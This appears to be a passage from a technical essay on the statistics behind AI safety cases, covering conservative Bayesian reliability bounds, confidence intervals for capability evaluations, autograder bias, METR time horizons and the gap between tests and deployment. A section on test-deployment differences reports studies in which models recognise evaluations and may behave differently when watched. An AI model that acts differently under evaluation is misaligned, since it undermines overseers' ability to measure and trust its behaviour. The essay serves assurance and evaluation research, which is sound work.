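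In the worst case consistent with these beliefs, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure add as much confidence as about 120 summer ones. That works out at a weight of about 12%, but here it follows from beliefs the assessor has stated and can defend with weather and traffic data. More winter driving helps less and less, because it can't remove the 10% doubt that summer is more dangerous. (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues state their theorem without its proof.)

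In this example only the season changes and the car stays the same, whereas a new AI model is a different system. For dangerous capabilities, "no worse than before" is usually the wrong starting belief, since developers train each model to be more capable than the last. The belief is easier to defend for safeguards. A developer who keeps the same filter around a new model, and shows that it blocks the same attacks at least as often, has reason for some confidence that the protection hasn't got worse. The filter may still fail against attacks that only a more capable model can carry out.

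Old records can also lack the detail that a new assessment needs. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* considers logs that record when a car's monitoring software failed but not whether it missed a hazard or raised a false alarm. Conclusions from such logs can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tries to be cautious. A developer who recorded how many harmful requests got past a filter, but not which kinds, would have a similar problem.

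If a system fails during testing, engineers may fix the fault, discard the earlier record and start counting again from zero. Littlewood and Wright showed in 1997 that it is more conservative to keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume that the fix changed nothing. In one of their cases, a system needs 4,602 trials if it never fails and 9,229 in total if it fails once.

### The worst case consistent with what one can justify

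Conservative Bayesian inference, discussed earlier for software that might have no faults, also works when nobody can claim perfection. An assessor who can't defend a full distribution over p may still be able to defend the statement that p is at most some small value ε with probability θ. Infinitely many priors agree with that statement, and the method finds the one that gives the lowest posterior confidence in the claim the developer wants to make, that p is at most b. This claim is weaker than the one the assessor already holds with probability θ, because b is larger than ε.

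After n clean trials, the likelihood of any value of p is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls as p rises. The worst prior can be found by asking where to put each part of the belief:

- The part θ must lie between 0 and ε and counts in favour of the claim. It does the claim least good at ε, where clean trials are least likely, so its contribution is θ(1 − ε)ⁿ.
- The other part, 1 − θ, can lie anywhere above ε. Between ε and b it would help the claim, so the worst prior puts it above b. Far above b the clean trials would soon rule it out. It does most damage just above b, where it contributes (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ.

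The lowest possible confidence in the claim is the first contribution divided by the sum of both:

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

Zhao and colleagues prove a more general version that allows for failures. The table uses a target ε of 1 in 100,000 and a claim b of 1 in 1,000.

| Prior confidence θ that p is at most 1 in 100,000 | Worst-case confidence that p is at most 1 in 1,000, after 300 clean trials | After 3,000 clean trials | Clean trials needed for 95% |
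|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no number is enough |
| 10% | 13% | 68% | 5,191 |
| 50% | 57% | 95% | 2,973 |
| 90% | 92% | 99.4% | 755 |

Running 300 trials changes the assessor's prior only a little, while 3,000 trials have a large effect unless θ is zero. The frequentist test needs 2,995 failure-free trials to support the same claim, almost exactly as many as an assessor with θ = 50% needs. Reading a frequentist 95% confidence level as a 95% probability is therefore, in effect, starting out 50% confident that the system meets a target a hundred times stricter.

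The same pattern holds for self-driving cars. A frequentist needs 275 million miles without a death to claim, with 95% confidence, that the cars are as safe as human drivers. Zhao and colleagues calculate that an assessor who is 90% confident beforehand that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million.

The reduction in testing is only as well justified as the choice of θ. For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ on simulations, or on checks of a simple safety subsystem that can stop the vehicle without relying on machine learning. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that the method could make the amount of testing feasible if confidence is already relatively high. A language model's refusals are produced by the model itself, so engineers can't check them in isolation as they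 could an emergency stop. The records of earlier models are of limited help. A predecessor that fails on average once in 10,000 uses has a 37% chance of completing 10,000 trials without a failure, so such a record is only weak evidence that p is below 1 in 100,000.

Testing also cannot support a claim stricter than the target. If b is smaller than ε, all of the probability θ could lie between b and ε, where it counts against the claim, so the guaranteed confidence is zero after any number of trials.

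### Allowing for failures and richer beliefs

One failure can greatly change the result. Suppose θ is 90% and the assessor also rules out values of p below one in a million. If one of the 3,000 trials fails, the worst-case confidence drops from 99.4% to 15%, because the worst case now puts the favourable part of the belief at p = one in a million, where any failure in 3,000 trials would be very unlikely.

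Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extend the method to assessors who can divide the possible values of p into several intervals and state a probability for each. They assess the chance that the system gets through its next m uses without failing, rather than confidence that p is below a limit. They prove that the worst prior puts each interval's probability at a single point, usually one end of the interval, so a computer can quickly solve an equation instead of searching infinitely many priors.

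Their results show how much the shape of an ordinary prior affects a prediction. With a uniform prior, 4,602 clean trials give a 99% chance that the next 46 uses will all succeed. If the assessor keeps only that prior's probabilities that p is below 1 in 1,000,000, between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 10,000, or above 1 in 10,000, the same prediction needs 46,861 clean trials in the worst case, about ten times as many. As the assessor adds more and narrower intervals, the worst case approaches the ordinary Bayesian answer.

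If a failure has occurred, the assessor needs at least three intervals, or the guaranteed chance of future success is zero however many trials succeed. With only two, the assessor's stated beliefs allow a prior in which the system either never fails or almost always fails, and the observed failure leaves only the second possibility. Salako and Muhammad expect people to find a zero too conservative for a system that has mostly worked, but they argue that the method is only as pessimistic as the assessor's stated beliefs and the evidence allow. Someone who thinks the result is absurd must know something about the system that they haven't stated, and they can add it as another interval if they can defend it.

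The most pessimistic prior also depends on the claim. The prior that is most pessimistic about whether p is below 1 in 1,000 is not the most pessimistic about the next 46 uses. A developer who works out a conservative prior for one claim and reuses it for another loses the guarantee that it is conservative.

Even a cautious prior on p can fail to account for doubt about the statistical model, such as whether trials are independent. Salako and Zhao consider assessors who give a 5% chance that successive tests tend to have the same result. As trials without failure accumulate, worst-case confidence rises to a peak, then falls towards zero. Confidence falls because an extremely long run of successes is very unlikely if trials are independent and p is above zero, but is expected if every test is effectively the same test. A tester who sees hundreds of thousands of refusals in a row should therefore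 check whether the prompts are too alike, or whether the grader is missing failures, before taking the run as proof of safety.

### Sets of priors and the charge of vagueness

Conservative Bayesian inference is one of a family of methods called imprecise probability. Supporters of these methods hold that a person with little evidence shouldn't claim an exact degree of belief. They represent the person's beliefs by all the priors that the evidence permits, update each one with Bayes's formula, and report the range of results. The width of the range shows how much the conclusion depends on a choice of prior that nobody can justify.

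In the example with θ = 10% and 3,000 clean trials, confidence that p is at most 1 in 1,000 ranges from 68% to 100%, depending on the prior. The upper end comes from priors that place all the probability above ε between ε and b. With θ = 50%, the range is 95% to 100%. If the assessor can say only that θ is between 50% and 80%, using 50% gives the lower end of the confidence range.

Critics object that such ranges can be too wide to act on. Suppose a model counts as dangerous if its p is above 1 in 1,000 and, as before, release is worthwhile only if the chance of danger is below 1 in 11. With θ = 10%, that chance lies between 0 and 32%, so release is worthwhile under some of the permitted priors but not others. An assessor who states no belief at all is worse off, because their range is 0 to 100% before the tests and remains so after a million clean trials. Someone with a single prior, even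 a rough one, would at least learn from the tests and reach a decision.

Supporters can answer that safety cases already have a rule for making decisions with the range. Because reviewers presume that the system is unsafe, the developer has to show that even the worst permitted prior favours release. Under a general version of this rule, which decision theorists call Γ-maximin, the decision-maker chooses the option with the best worst-case expected outcome across all the priors in the set. With θ = 10%, the worst-case chance of danger falls below 1 in 11 after 4,543 clean trials. The developer who has run 3,000 clean trials therefore needs 1,543 more, all clean, or can look for evidence that would justify a higher θ.

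This rule works for deciding whether to release a model if withholding it is safe. If delay could also do harm, for example because defenders need the model to find security flaws before attackers do, both options have a worst case and the rule can't simply favour waiting. The rule also doesn't help an assessor who cannot defend any θ above zero. If the assessor picked a prior anyway and updated it on the test results, as a critic would propose, the resulting probability would depend on a belief they can't defend.

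## Error bars on capability evaluations

A prior usually matters less in a capability evaluation than in a test of safeguards, because a model that answers 1,000 questions normally gets some right and some wrong, and that much data outweighs most priors. The evaluator's other choices can still change the reported range a great deal, such as whether ten attempts at one task count as ten observations, and whether the score should apply only to the test questions or also to others like them.

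### Standard errors and repeated answers

When Miller wrote in 2024, evaluation scores rarely came with error bars. Miller's basic method treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger pool. If a model answers a share s of n questions correctly, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n), and the 95% confidence interval is s plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. A score of 80% on 1,000 questions gives an interval of 77.5% to 82.5%.

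The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but often they aren't. In a reading test with several questions about each passage, a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for this by adding a term for every pair of questions in the same group. On DROP, a test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, clustering raised the standard error for an Anthropic model from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of questions, the test gave about as much information as 1,000 independent questions would. On a test with 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, the standard error nearly doubled.

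Evaluators can also ask each question several times. In Miller's example, a third of the variance (the square of the standard error) comes from the chance selection of questions and two-thirds from chance variation in the model's answers. Two answers per question cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but repetition can't cut it by more than two-thirds. Miller advises against lowering the model's "temperature", its randomness setting, to get steadier answers, because that changes the behaviour under study. In one example, it also triples the part of the variance that repetition can't remove.

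When two models answer the same questions, Miller recommends taking the difference between their scores on each question. Models tend to do badly on the same questions, so much of the variation cancels out. If the two models' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the difference without extra testing.

### The same questions or similar ones

Variance from the choice of questions matters only if the score is meant to apply beyond those questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", performance on the fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", performance on all the questions that could have been in the set.

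Suppose a model answers each of a benchmark's 100 questions ten times, always getting the same 80 right and the other 20 wrong. Its benchmark accuracy is 80% with almost no uncertainty, because another run would give the same score. But a new set of 100 questions might contain 15 or 25 that it fails, so the 95% interval for its generalized accuracy is about 72% to 88%. A second model has an 80% chance of getting any question right on each attempt. It also scores about 80%, but its 95% intervals for benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy both run from about 77.5% to 82.5%.

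Real tests show a similar contrast. NIST describes two tasks on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. The models solved word problems about small tables of data in one task and judged whether logical arguments were valid in the other. They were more consistent when repeating a question on the table task than on the logic task, but their performance also varied more from one table question to the next.

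Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with a mixed model, a method widely used in other fields. In its simplest form, it sets the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(p/(1 − p)), equal to the AI model's ability minus the question's difficulty. It treats the difficulties as random draws from a common distribution. Because every AI model answers the same questions, the evaluator can use their combined answers to distinguish hard questions from weak models.

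The report applies this to 22 frontier models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. On GPQA-Diamond, NIST compared three ways of calculating the intervals, which gave similar accuracy estimates but different widths. For benchmark accuracy, the textbook formula gave intervals much wider than necessary because it includes uncertainty from sampling the questions, even though the benchmark's questions are fixed. For generalized accuracy, the same formula was valid but imprecise. Averaging repeated answers to each question narrowed the intervals, and the mixed model narrowed them further but required more assumptions. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

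A safety case needs both quantities at different levels. In the cyber template, the lowest claim is that the model scored no higher than an apprentice on a particular set of exercises, which is about benchmark accuracy. The claim above it is about the model's skill, so it needs the wider interval for generalized accuracy. (Neither interval allows for testers who failed to bring out the model's full ability, or for a model that recognised the test and behaved differently.)

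### Tests with few questions

Many tests of dangerous capabilities have fewer than 100 tasks because experts have to write each one. Miller's interval relies on the central limit theorem, which guarantees that averages follow a bell curve only when the sample is large. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how inaccurate intervals based on the theorem are when the sample is small.

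One study simulated evaluations in which the model's true accuracy was known. It drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100%, and for each one generated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 tests. It then calculated intervals by several methods and measured each method's coverage, which is the share of its intervals that contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the bell-curve intervals had 92.5% coverage instead of the intended 95%, and with fewer questions they did worse. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the test's results, also fell short. The Wilson interval, a frequentist method from 1927, and the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior both performed well at every size.

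The bell-curve interval fails most obviously when scores are near 0% or 100%. A score of 19 out of 20 gives a range of 85% to 105%. With 0 out of 20, the standard error is √(0 × 1/20) = 0, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if 20 failures proved that the model could never succeed. Bowyer and colleagues found both problems in real results from a 20-question test in which models spell words using a separate software tool for each letter.

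Wilson's method avoids this by calculating the standard error from each candidate value of p instead of from the observed score. It keeps the values of p that lie within 1.96 standard errors of the score. For 0 out of 20, the upper limit is where

p = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/20), which gives p = 1.96²/(20 + 1.96²) = 16.1%.

The Bayesian posterior is a Beta distribution with a = 1 and b = 21, so the upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/21), which is also 16.1%. The Clopper–Pearson limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/20), or 16.8%. (The one-sided version used earlier for safeguard tests would give 13.9%.)

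The last column of the table shows each method's coverage for a model that succeeds 1% of the time on a 100-question test. Bowyer and colleagues did not simulate a success rate that low, but low rates matter when a rare success could do great harm.

| Method | 95% interval for 0 out of 20 | Coverage with 100 questions when p is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 0% to 0% | 63% |
| Wilson | 0% to 16.1% | 92% |
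| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 16.8% | 98% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.1% to 16.1% | 92% |

The bell-curve method does so badly here because 37% of such tests would have no successes, and the method would then give an interval from 0% to 0%. The other three methods come from different schools, but their answers for 0 out of 20 are so similar that a decision-maker would hardly notice the difference.

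The main simulation favored the Bayesian method because the true accuracies were drawn from the same uniform distribution that the method uses as its prior. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with true accuracies concentrated around 50%, 83% or 17%, and with fixed values of 50%, 80% and 95%. When the prior didn't match the true accuracies, the Bayesian intervals tended to be too wide in small tests, but their coverage was generally no worse than that of intervals based on the bell curve.

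For clustered questions, Miller's adjusted standard errors also gave too little coverage in small tests. The only method that worked at every size was a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster. The data again came from that same model, so the result shows only that the method works when its assumptions hold. Bowyer and colleagues knew of no ready-made frequentist alternative for small clustered tests.

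The two schools can disagree more sharply when an evaluator compares two models. Suppose an earlier model solved 0 of 20 tasks and its successor solved 3 of 20 other tasks of the same kind. A Bayesian with uniform priors would put the probability that the successor is more capable at 94.7%. A frequentist might use Fisher's exact test, which gives the chance that all three successes would come from the successor if the two models were equally capable. That chance is (20 × 19 × 18)/(40 × 39 × 38), or 11.5%, so the developer could report "no significant difference".

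A 1969 proof by the statistician Patricia Altham, which Bowyer and colleagues mention, explains the gap. Fisher's test is equivalent to a Bayesian analysis with extreme priors, under which one model starts out as perfect and the other as useless. In this example, the useless one is the successor, so the test is conservative about concluding that capability has risen, whereas reviewers of a safety case need to be cautious about concluding that it hasn't.

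### Sharing information between tasks

Most tests of agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) contain a few attempts at each of several tasks, grouped by subject, rather than independent questions. A single task can cost hundreds of dollars to run. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a method and software package that AISI developed for such data. The method uses hierarchical Bayesian models, which resemble NIST's mixed models with priors added.

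A hierarchical model gives each task its own success rate and assumes that these rates come from a common distribution. It estimates the rates, their average and their spread all at once. The estimate for each task then lies between the task's own score and the group's average. In a simplified version, the weight on the task's own score is

τ²/(τ² + s²),

where τ is the spread of true success rates between tasks and s is the standard error of that task's score. If the group averages 50% with a spread of 10 points, a task with 8 successes in 10 attempts gets a weight of 38%, and its estimate is about 62%. With 800 successes in 1,000 attempts, the weight is 98% and the estimate stays close to 80%.

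This shrinkage protects against reading too much into a lucky run, but it can also mislead a safety assessor. If a model is mediocre at most cyber tasks but dangerous at one, its successes in a few attempts at that task will look like luck, and the estimate will move towards the harmless average. An assessor who suspects this should run more attempts at that task or put it in a separate group.

In the first of three examples from Luettgau and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. HiBayES estimated its accuracy at 47% for coding, with a 95% credible interval of 44% to 49%, and at 84% for reasoning, with an interval of 83% to 85%. Luettgau and colleagues warn that conventional standard errors are much narrower and could make people overconfident. But they compare one standard error either side of the estimate, which is roughly a 68% interval,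 with a 95% interval. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals from the same data are 44% to 50% for coding and 83% to 85% for reasoning, so the two methods agree here.

The overall score depends much more on the method. Pooling all the answers gives 78%, because most of the questions were about reasoning, where the score was higher. HiBayES gives roughly two-thirds, midway between the scores for the two subjects, because it weights the subjects equally. A frequentist analysis could also use equal weights.

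The second example compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks. Conventional tests found that GPT-4o was better on two of them. HiBayES led to similar conclusions and also showed how large each difference was.

The third example shows a clearer benefit from modelling the data's structure. Four AI models made about ten attempts at each of the 165 tasks in GAIA, a test for AI assistants, sometimes with different amounts of reasoning. On most tasks, a model either succeeded every time or failed every time. Ten attempts at a task that a model always fails contain little more information than one, so treating all 11,650 results as independent would greatly overstate the evidence. A statistical model with a separate success rate for each task fitted the data better than one without. In this analysis, more reasoning helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty, but did not clearly help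 o1 on the hardest tasks.

Luettgau and colleagues recommend HiBayES for tests with fewer than 20 results per evaluation, and the AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* announcement promotes it as a way to save on testing. None of the three examples tests it on so few results, since each has thousands in total. The prior matters a great deal when there are few results. In the first example, the prior for the spread between subjects has a scale of 0.1 in log-odds, which is at most 2.5 percentage points of accuracy. Luettgau and colleagues call their priors "mildly informative", and with thousands of answers the data easily overrode this one. But if each subject had only 20 questions, and the model scored 85% on one subject and 45% on the other, the same prior would leave the two estimates only about two points apart.

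They do recommend simulating scores from the prior alone and checking whether the results are plausible, which would catch this. This prior would almost never produce scores 40 points apart on two subjects, which is a good reason to choose a wider one before testing a model whose abilities are uneven.

Another of their recommendations is riskier for small tests. If one model's credible interval lies entirely within another's, they conclude that the two perform equally well. Suppose a model judged safe scored 500 out of 1,000 and a new one scored 6 out of 10. With a uniform prior, the intervals are 47% to 53% and 31% to 83%. Under this rule the models would count as equivalent, even though the new one could be 30 points better. A developer could make this conclusion more likely by testing the new model less.

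### Errors by automated graders

All these methods assume that the answers have been marked correctly. Increasingly, another language model does the marking. The AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* lists some known biases of these "autograders", which tend to give higher marks to models from their own family, longer answers, and answers in a particular style or with certain keywords. Grading more answers does not average out these biases, because the grader repeats them.

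*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) extends AISI's approach to measure the AI model and its grader together. Humans and the autograder both mark answers, and a statistical model explains each mark as a weighted sum of factors, such as which AI model wrote the answer, how long it was, and whether a human or the autograder marked it. The weight on the last factor shows how lenient the autograder is compared with a human, and because the method is Bayesian, it also gives the uncertainty of that weight. The method works for pass-or-fail marks, ratings and counts of mistakes.

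Correcting for an autograder's mistakes can shift a pass rate by much more than its error bar. Suppose an autograder passes 600 out of 1,000 answers, which gives a conventional 95% interval of 57% to 63%. Human experts then check 50 of the passes and agree with 40. If the autograder never fails a good answer, the true pass rate is roughly 40% to 54%, entirely below the original interval. The corrected range is also more than twice as wide, mainly because it depends on only 50 human checks. Having the autograder mark another 10,000 answers would barely narrow it.

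A lenient grader overstates a model's capabilities, which errs on the safe side in a test for dangerous skills. The same leniency is dangerous when the grader judges whether a model properly refused a harmful request. If the human experts make the same mistakes as the autograder, comparing their grades can't reveal those mistakes.

### METR's time horizons

The widest intervals in common use belong to the "time horizons" published by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR fits a curve to the model's results:

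chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time for a task, h is the time horizon, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. To find the interval, METR draws random samples from its families of related tasks, then from the tasks in each family and the attempts at each task, and refits the curve each time.

METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval of 170 to 729 minutes. The estimate from an earlier set of tasks was 289 minutes, with an interval of 110 to 1,268. The new set had 228 tasks, up from 170, including 31 that take humans eight hours or more, up from 14. The additional long tasks were the main reason the upper limit fell. However, METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 tasks and estimated the rest.

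Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and explains that the model had nearly exhausted the set of tasks. This is the 0 out of 20 problem in reverse, because when a model solves most of the hardest tasks, the results give little evidence of its upper limit. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration in progress was real or a statistical artefact. Suppose a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above 24 hours. The estimate of 12 hours would be half the limit, but the data could not rule out a horizon far above it.

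The shape of the curve matters most for models this close to the limit of the test. METR (2026) also changed the data for Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made the model's results strictly better, yet its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The occasional failures on easy tasks had made the curve slope gently. Without them, the curve could fall more steeply and reach 50% sooner.

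METR then compared several curves by how well they predicted results on task families left out of the fit. The best predictor used a single slope for all models, which is an extreme form of sharing information between them. It put the horizon of Opus 4.6 at a little over 8 hours. Leaving out the publicly available tasks gave about 7 hours, mostly because the model had done very well on a few of them. All these results lie within the original interval, and METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

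However, the intervals treat the human times as exact. METR found that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of the task's true length. It estimated, very uncertainly, that correcting for this noise could lower the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) included the uncertainty in human times, which made the intervals 14% wider. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, the opposite direction from METR's correction. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies all the human times by the same factor changes every horizon but does not affect their growth rate.

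Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian found that tasks taking humans 2 minutes and tasks taking 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Increasing a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This means a wide interval in minutes may correspond to a narrow range of ability, or the reverse.

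In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR has added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of the open-ended tasks, models designed new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The longer tasks should help with the upper limits, but the open-ended ones bring back the problem of grading, since people have to judge the results and may disagree.

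### When frequentists and Bayesians agree

With several hundred independent results and a score well away from 0% or 100%, it makes little difference whether an evaluator reports a Bayesian or a frequentist interval. For a score of 850 out of 1,000, every method in the table gives an interval of about 83% to 87%. Even a prior worth 20 questions and centred on 50% would move that estimate by less than one percentage point, whereas it would move the estimate for a score of 17 out of 20 from 85% to about 68%.

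This holds only if the results are independent, and for hierarchical data the number of groups also matters. NIST's mixed models and AISI's hierarchical models both estimate how much success rates vary between questions or tasks. With hundreds of questions, the data determine that spread. The first HiBayES example has only two subjects, so the spread between subjects is estimated from two numbers, and the prior will strongly influence any prediction about a third subject, however many questions each of the first two contains.

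A Bayesian could report a much narrower range for a time horizon than a frequentist. METR found that horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, so the trend would put Opus 4.6's horizon at about 8 hours. A confident prior centred on that figure would make 66 hours look almost impossible. But it would also make a sudden jump in capability hard to detect, and detecting such jumps is one of the main reasons to run the test. A developer who uses the trend this way should also report the interval from the test results alone, so that a reviewer can see how much of the reassurance comes from the prior.

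## From test results to deployment

Even an interval that doesn't depend on a prior describes only how a model performs in the test. To apply it to the released model, both frequentists and Bayesians have to assume that the test cases resemble real uses closely enough for test performance to predict performance in real use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, write this assumption as D_eval = D_deploy, meaning that the queries in the evaluation and those in deployment come from the same distribution. If they don't, the 95% level of a frequentist or Bayesian interval does not apply to real use.

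### How tests differ from real use

Capability elicitation is testers' effort to bring out a model's best performance. Users with better prompts, better tools or more patience may get more out of the model than the testers did, so weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. AISI's token limit had this effect on GPT-5.5. The wording of instructions also affects results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes tests of 14 frontier models. The agents often handled software service failures well, but made mistakes when someone reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. The usual interval around a score from a single wording therefore leaves out the error due to the choice of wording.

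A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), Needham and colleagues found that frontier models could tell transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use better than chance, though the best model did worse than a simple human baseline. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that, in all six models it studied, a simple classifier could separate test prompts from deployment prompts by reading the model's internal activity. Given one of each, the classifier would pick out the test prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

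It is hard to know how recognising a test affects a model's results. The model might behave well because testers are watching, or badly because nothing in a simulation has real consequences (*EvalDetectBench*, 2026). Developers can compare how often a model mentions being in a test during evaluations and during ordinary use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found similar rates in both for a model called Beam, except on a test of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safeguards). But this comparison misses cases where a model recognises a test without mentioning it, which Beam's developers accept can happen.

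People use a released model in ways that testers did not expect, and attackers adapt to the defences they meet. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI have tried to make tests more like real use. Their method, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, keeps the opening of a real conversation with an older model and has the new model write the next response. In a study of GPT-5.4, they looked at kinds of bad behaviour whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold. They report that this method predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately challenging prompts, which is barely better than chance.

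Replay also has gaps, because conversations that people wrote for an older model can't include an attack that only became worth trying with the new one. Williams and colleagues consider tool use the hardest case, because a faithful replay may require rebuilding the files and services the model was working with.

Tests can also become too easy. Suppose one model fails 1% of tasks and a better one fails 0.1%. The weaker model gets 100 out of 100 with probability 37% and the better one with probability 90%, so a perfect score hardly distinguishes them, and it gives no information about tasks harder than the ones tested. Axios reported that Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its most concrete tests had become too easy. Before that, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Claude Opus 4.6 had already saturated most of Anthropic's autonomy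 tests, and that Anthropic's conclusion about the model rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

The measures that still work can give conflicting results. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that an unreleased model was only 1.5 points ahead on a general capability index, which is about a month of progress. But it scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. Mowshowitz guesses that the index understates the gain.

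### Biases that more trials don't remove

Suppose a model solves 40% of tasks on average when testers run it, but would solve 45% for a skilled user. The table shows what happens as the test grows, assuming an observed score of exactly 40%. The last column shows the interval for an evaluator who allows for bias.

| Trials | Ordinary 95% interval | Chance that such an interval contains 45% | 95% interval allowing for bias |
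|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% to 50% | 82% | 31% to 59% |
| 1,000 | 37% to 43% | 10% | 35% to 55% |
| 10,000 | 39% to 41% | almost 0 | 35% to 55% |

The ordinary interval closes in on the wrong number. For a test with success rate s and n trials, the expected squared error is

s(1 − s)/n + bias²,

and only the first term shrinks as n grows.

A Bayesian can treat the bias as another unknown with its own prior:

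success rate in use = success rate in the test + bias.

The evaluator in the last column expects users to do five points better than testers, with a standard deviation of five points. The standard deviation of the total is then √(SE² + 5²), where SE is the test's standard error in points. However many trials the evaluator runs, the interval extends at least about ten points on either side of 45%, because the test results don't depend on the bias.

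Testers could rerun a sample of tasks with far more effort to see how much the score rises, or compare earlier forecasts with what happened after release. The Daily Pac's *OpenAI's Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold for OpenAI's replay method and worst errors of roughly tenfold, based on about 1.3 million conversations.

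Those two figures are enough for a rough prior. If the errors followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a median error of 1.5-fold would put 95% of true rates within a factor of about 3.2 of the forecast. For a forecast of 10 in 100,000, that range would be about 3 to 32 in 100,000. But under that curve, a tenfold error would occur only about once in 8,000 forecasts, so the prior should probably give very large errors more probability.

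An evaluator who doesn't want to put a prior on the bias can instead work out how large a bias would overturn the conclusion. After 300 trials with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability is about 1%. If the threshold is also 1%, any unfavourable bias overturns the claim. After 3,000 trials with no failures, the limit is about 0.1%. The extra trials don't reduce the bias, but the claim now holds even if real attackers succeed ten times as often as the testers.

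That calculation assumes that attackers do the same kinds of thing as testers, only better. If a share w of real uses is of a kind nobody tested, with failure probability r, the overall failure probability is

p = (1 − w) × p_test + w × r.

Suppose 1% of uses in deployment are unlike those tested (w = 1%), and the failure rate in those uses, r, could be anything. After 3,000 clean trials, the overall failure rate p could still be as high as 1.1%, and another million clean trials of the familiar kind would lower that only to about 1%. The developer would do better to find out what the untested 1% of uses are.

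### One failure in a billion hours

Some failures are so harmful that they must be rarer than even a perfectly representative test can show. The usual example is the aircraft standard discussed earlier, about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in 1993, as did Littlewood and Strigini, that testing alone can't establish such a rate. A billion hours is about 115,000 years, and testing 1,000 copies at once would still take more than a century.

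Engineers accept the original argument but reply that they have other evidence. They also rely on prior confidence that the software has no critical faults, and they build up assurance in stages as the fleet grows. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that with both, about 10,000 hours of testing might be adequate. Developers of a language model can't credibly claim that it has no faults, but they can still release it in stages. Each stage provides evidence from real use, though early users may be less hostile than later ones.

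Deployed language models answer billions of queries a day, according to Jones and colleagues, so a billion trials can accumulate in a day. But those trials happen after release, and someone has to check the answers. The volume also means that the failure probability must be much smaller. At a billion queries a day, a 95% chance of a year without a failure would require p to be below about 1.4 in 10 trillion. Supporting that limit with 95% confidence would take about 58 years of the same traffic without a failure.

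### Forecasting from the worst queries

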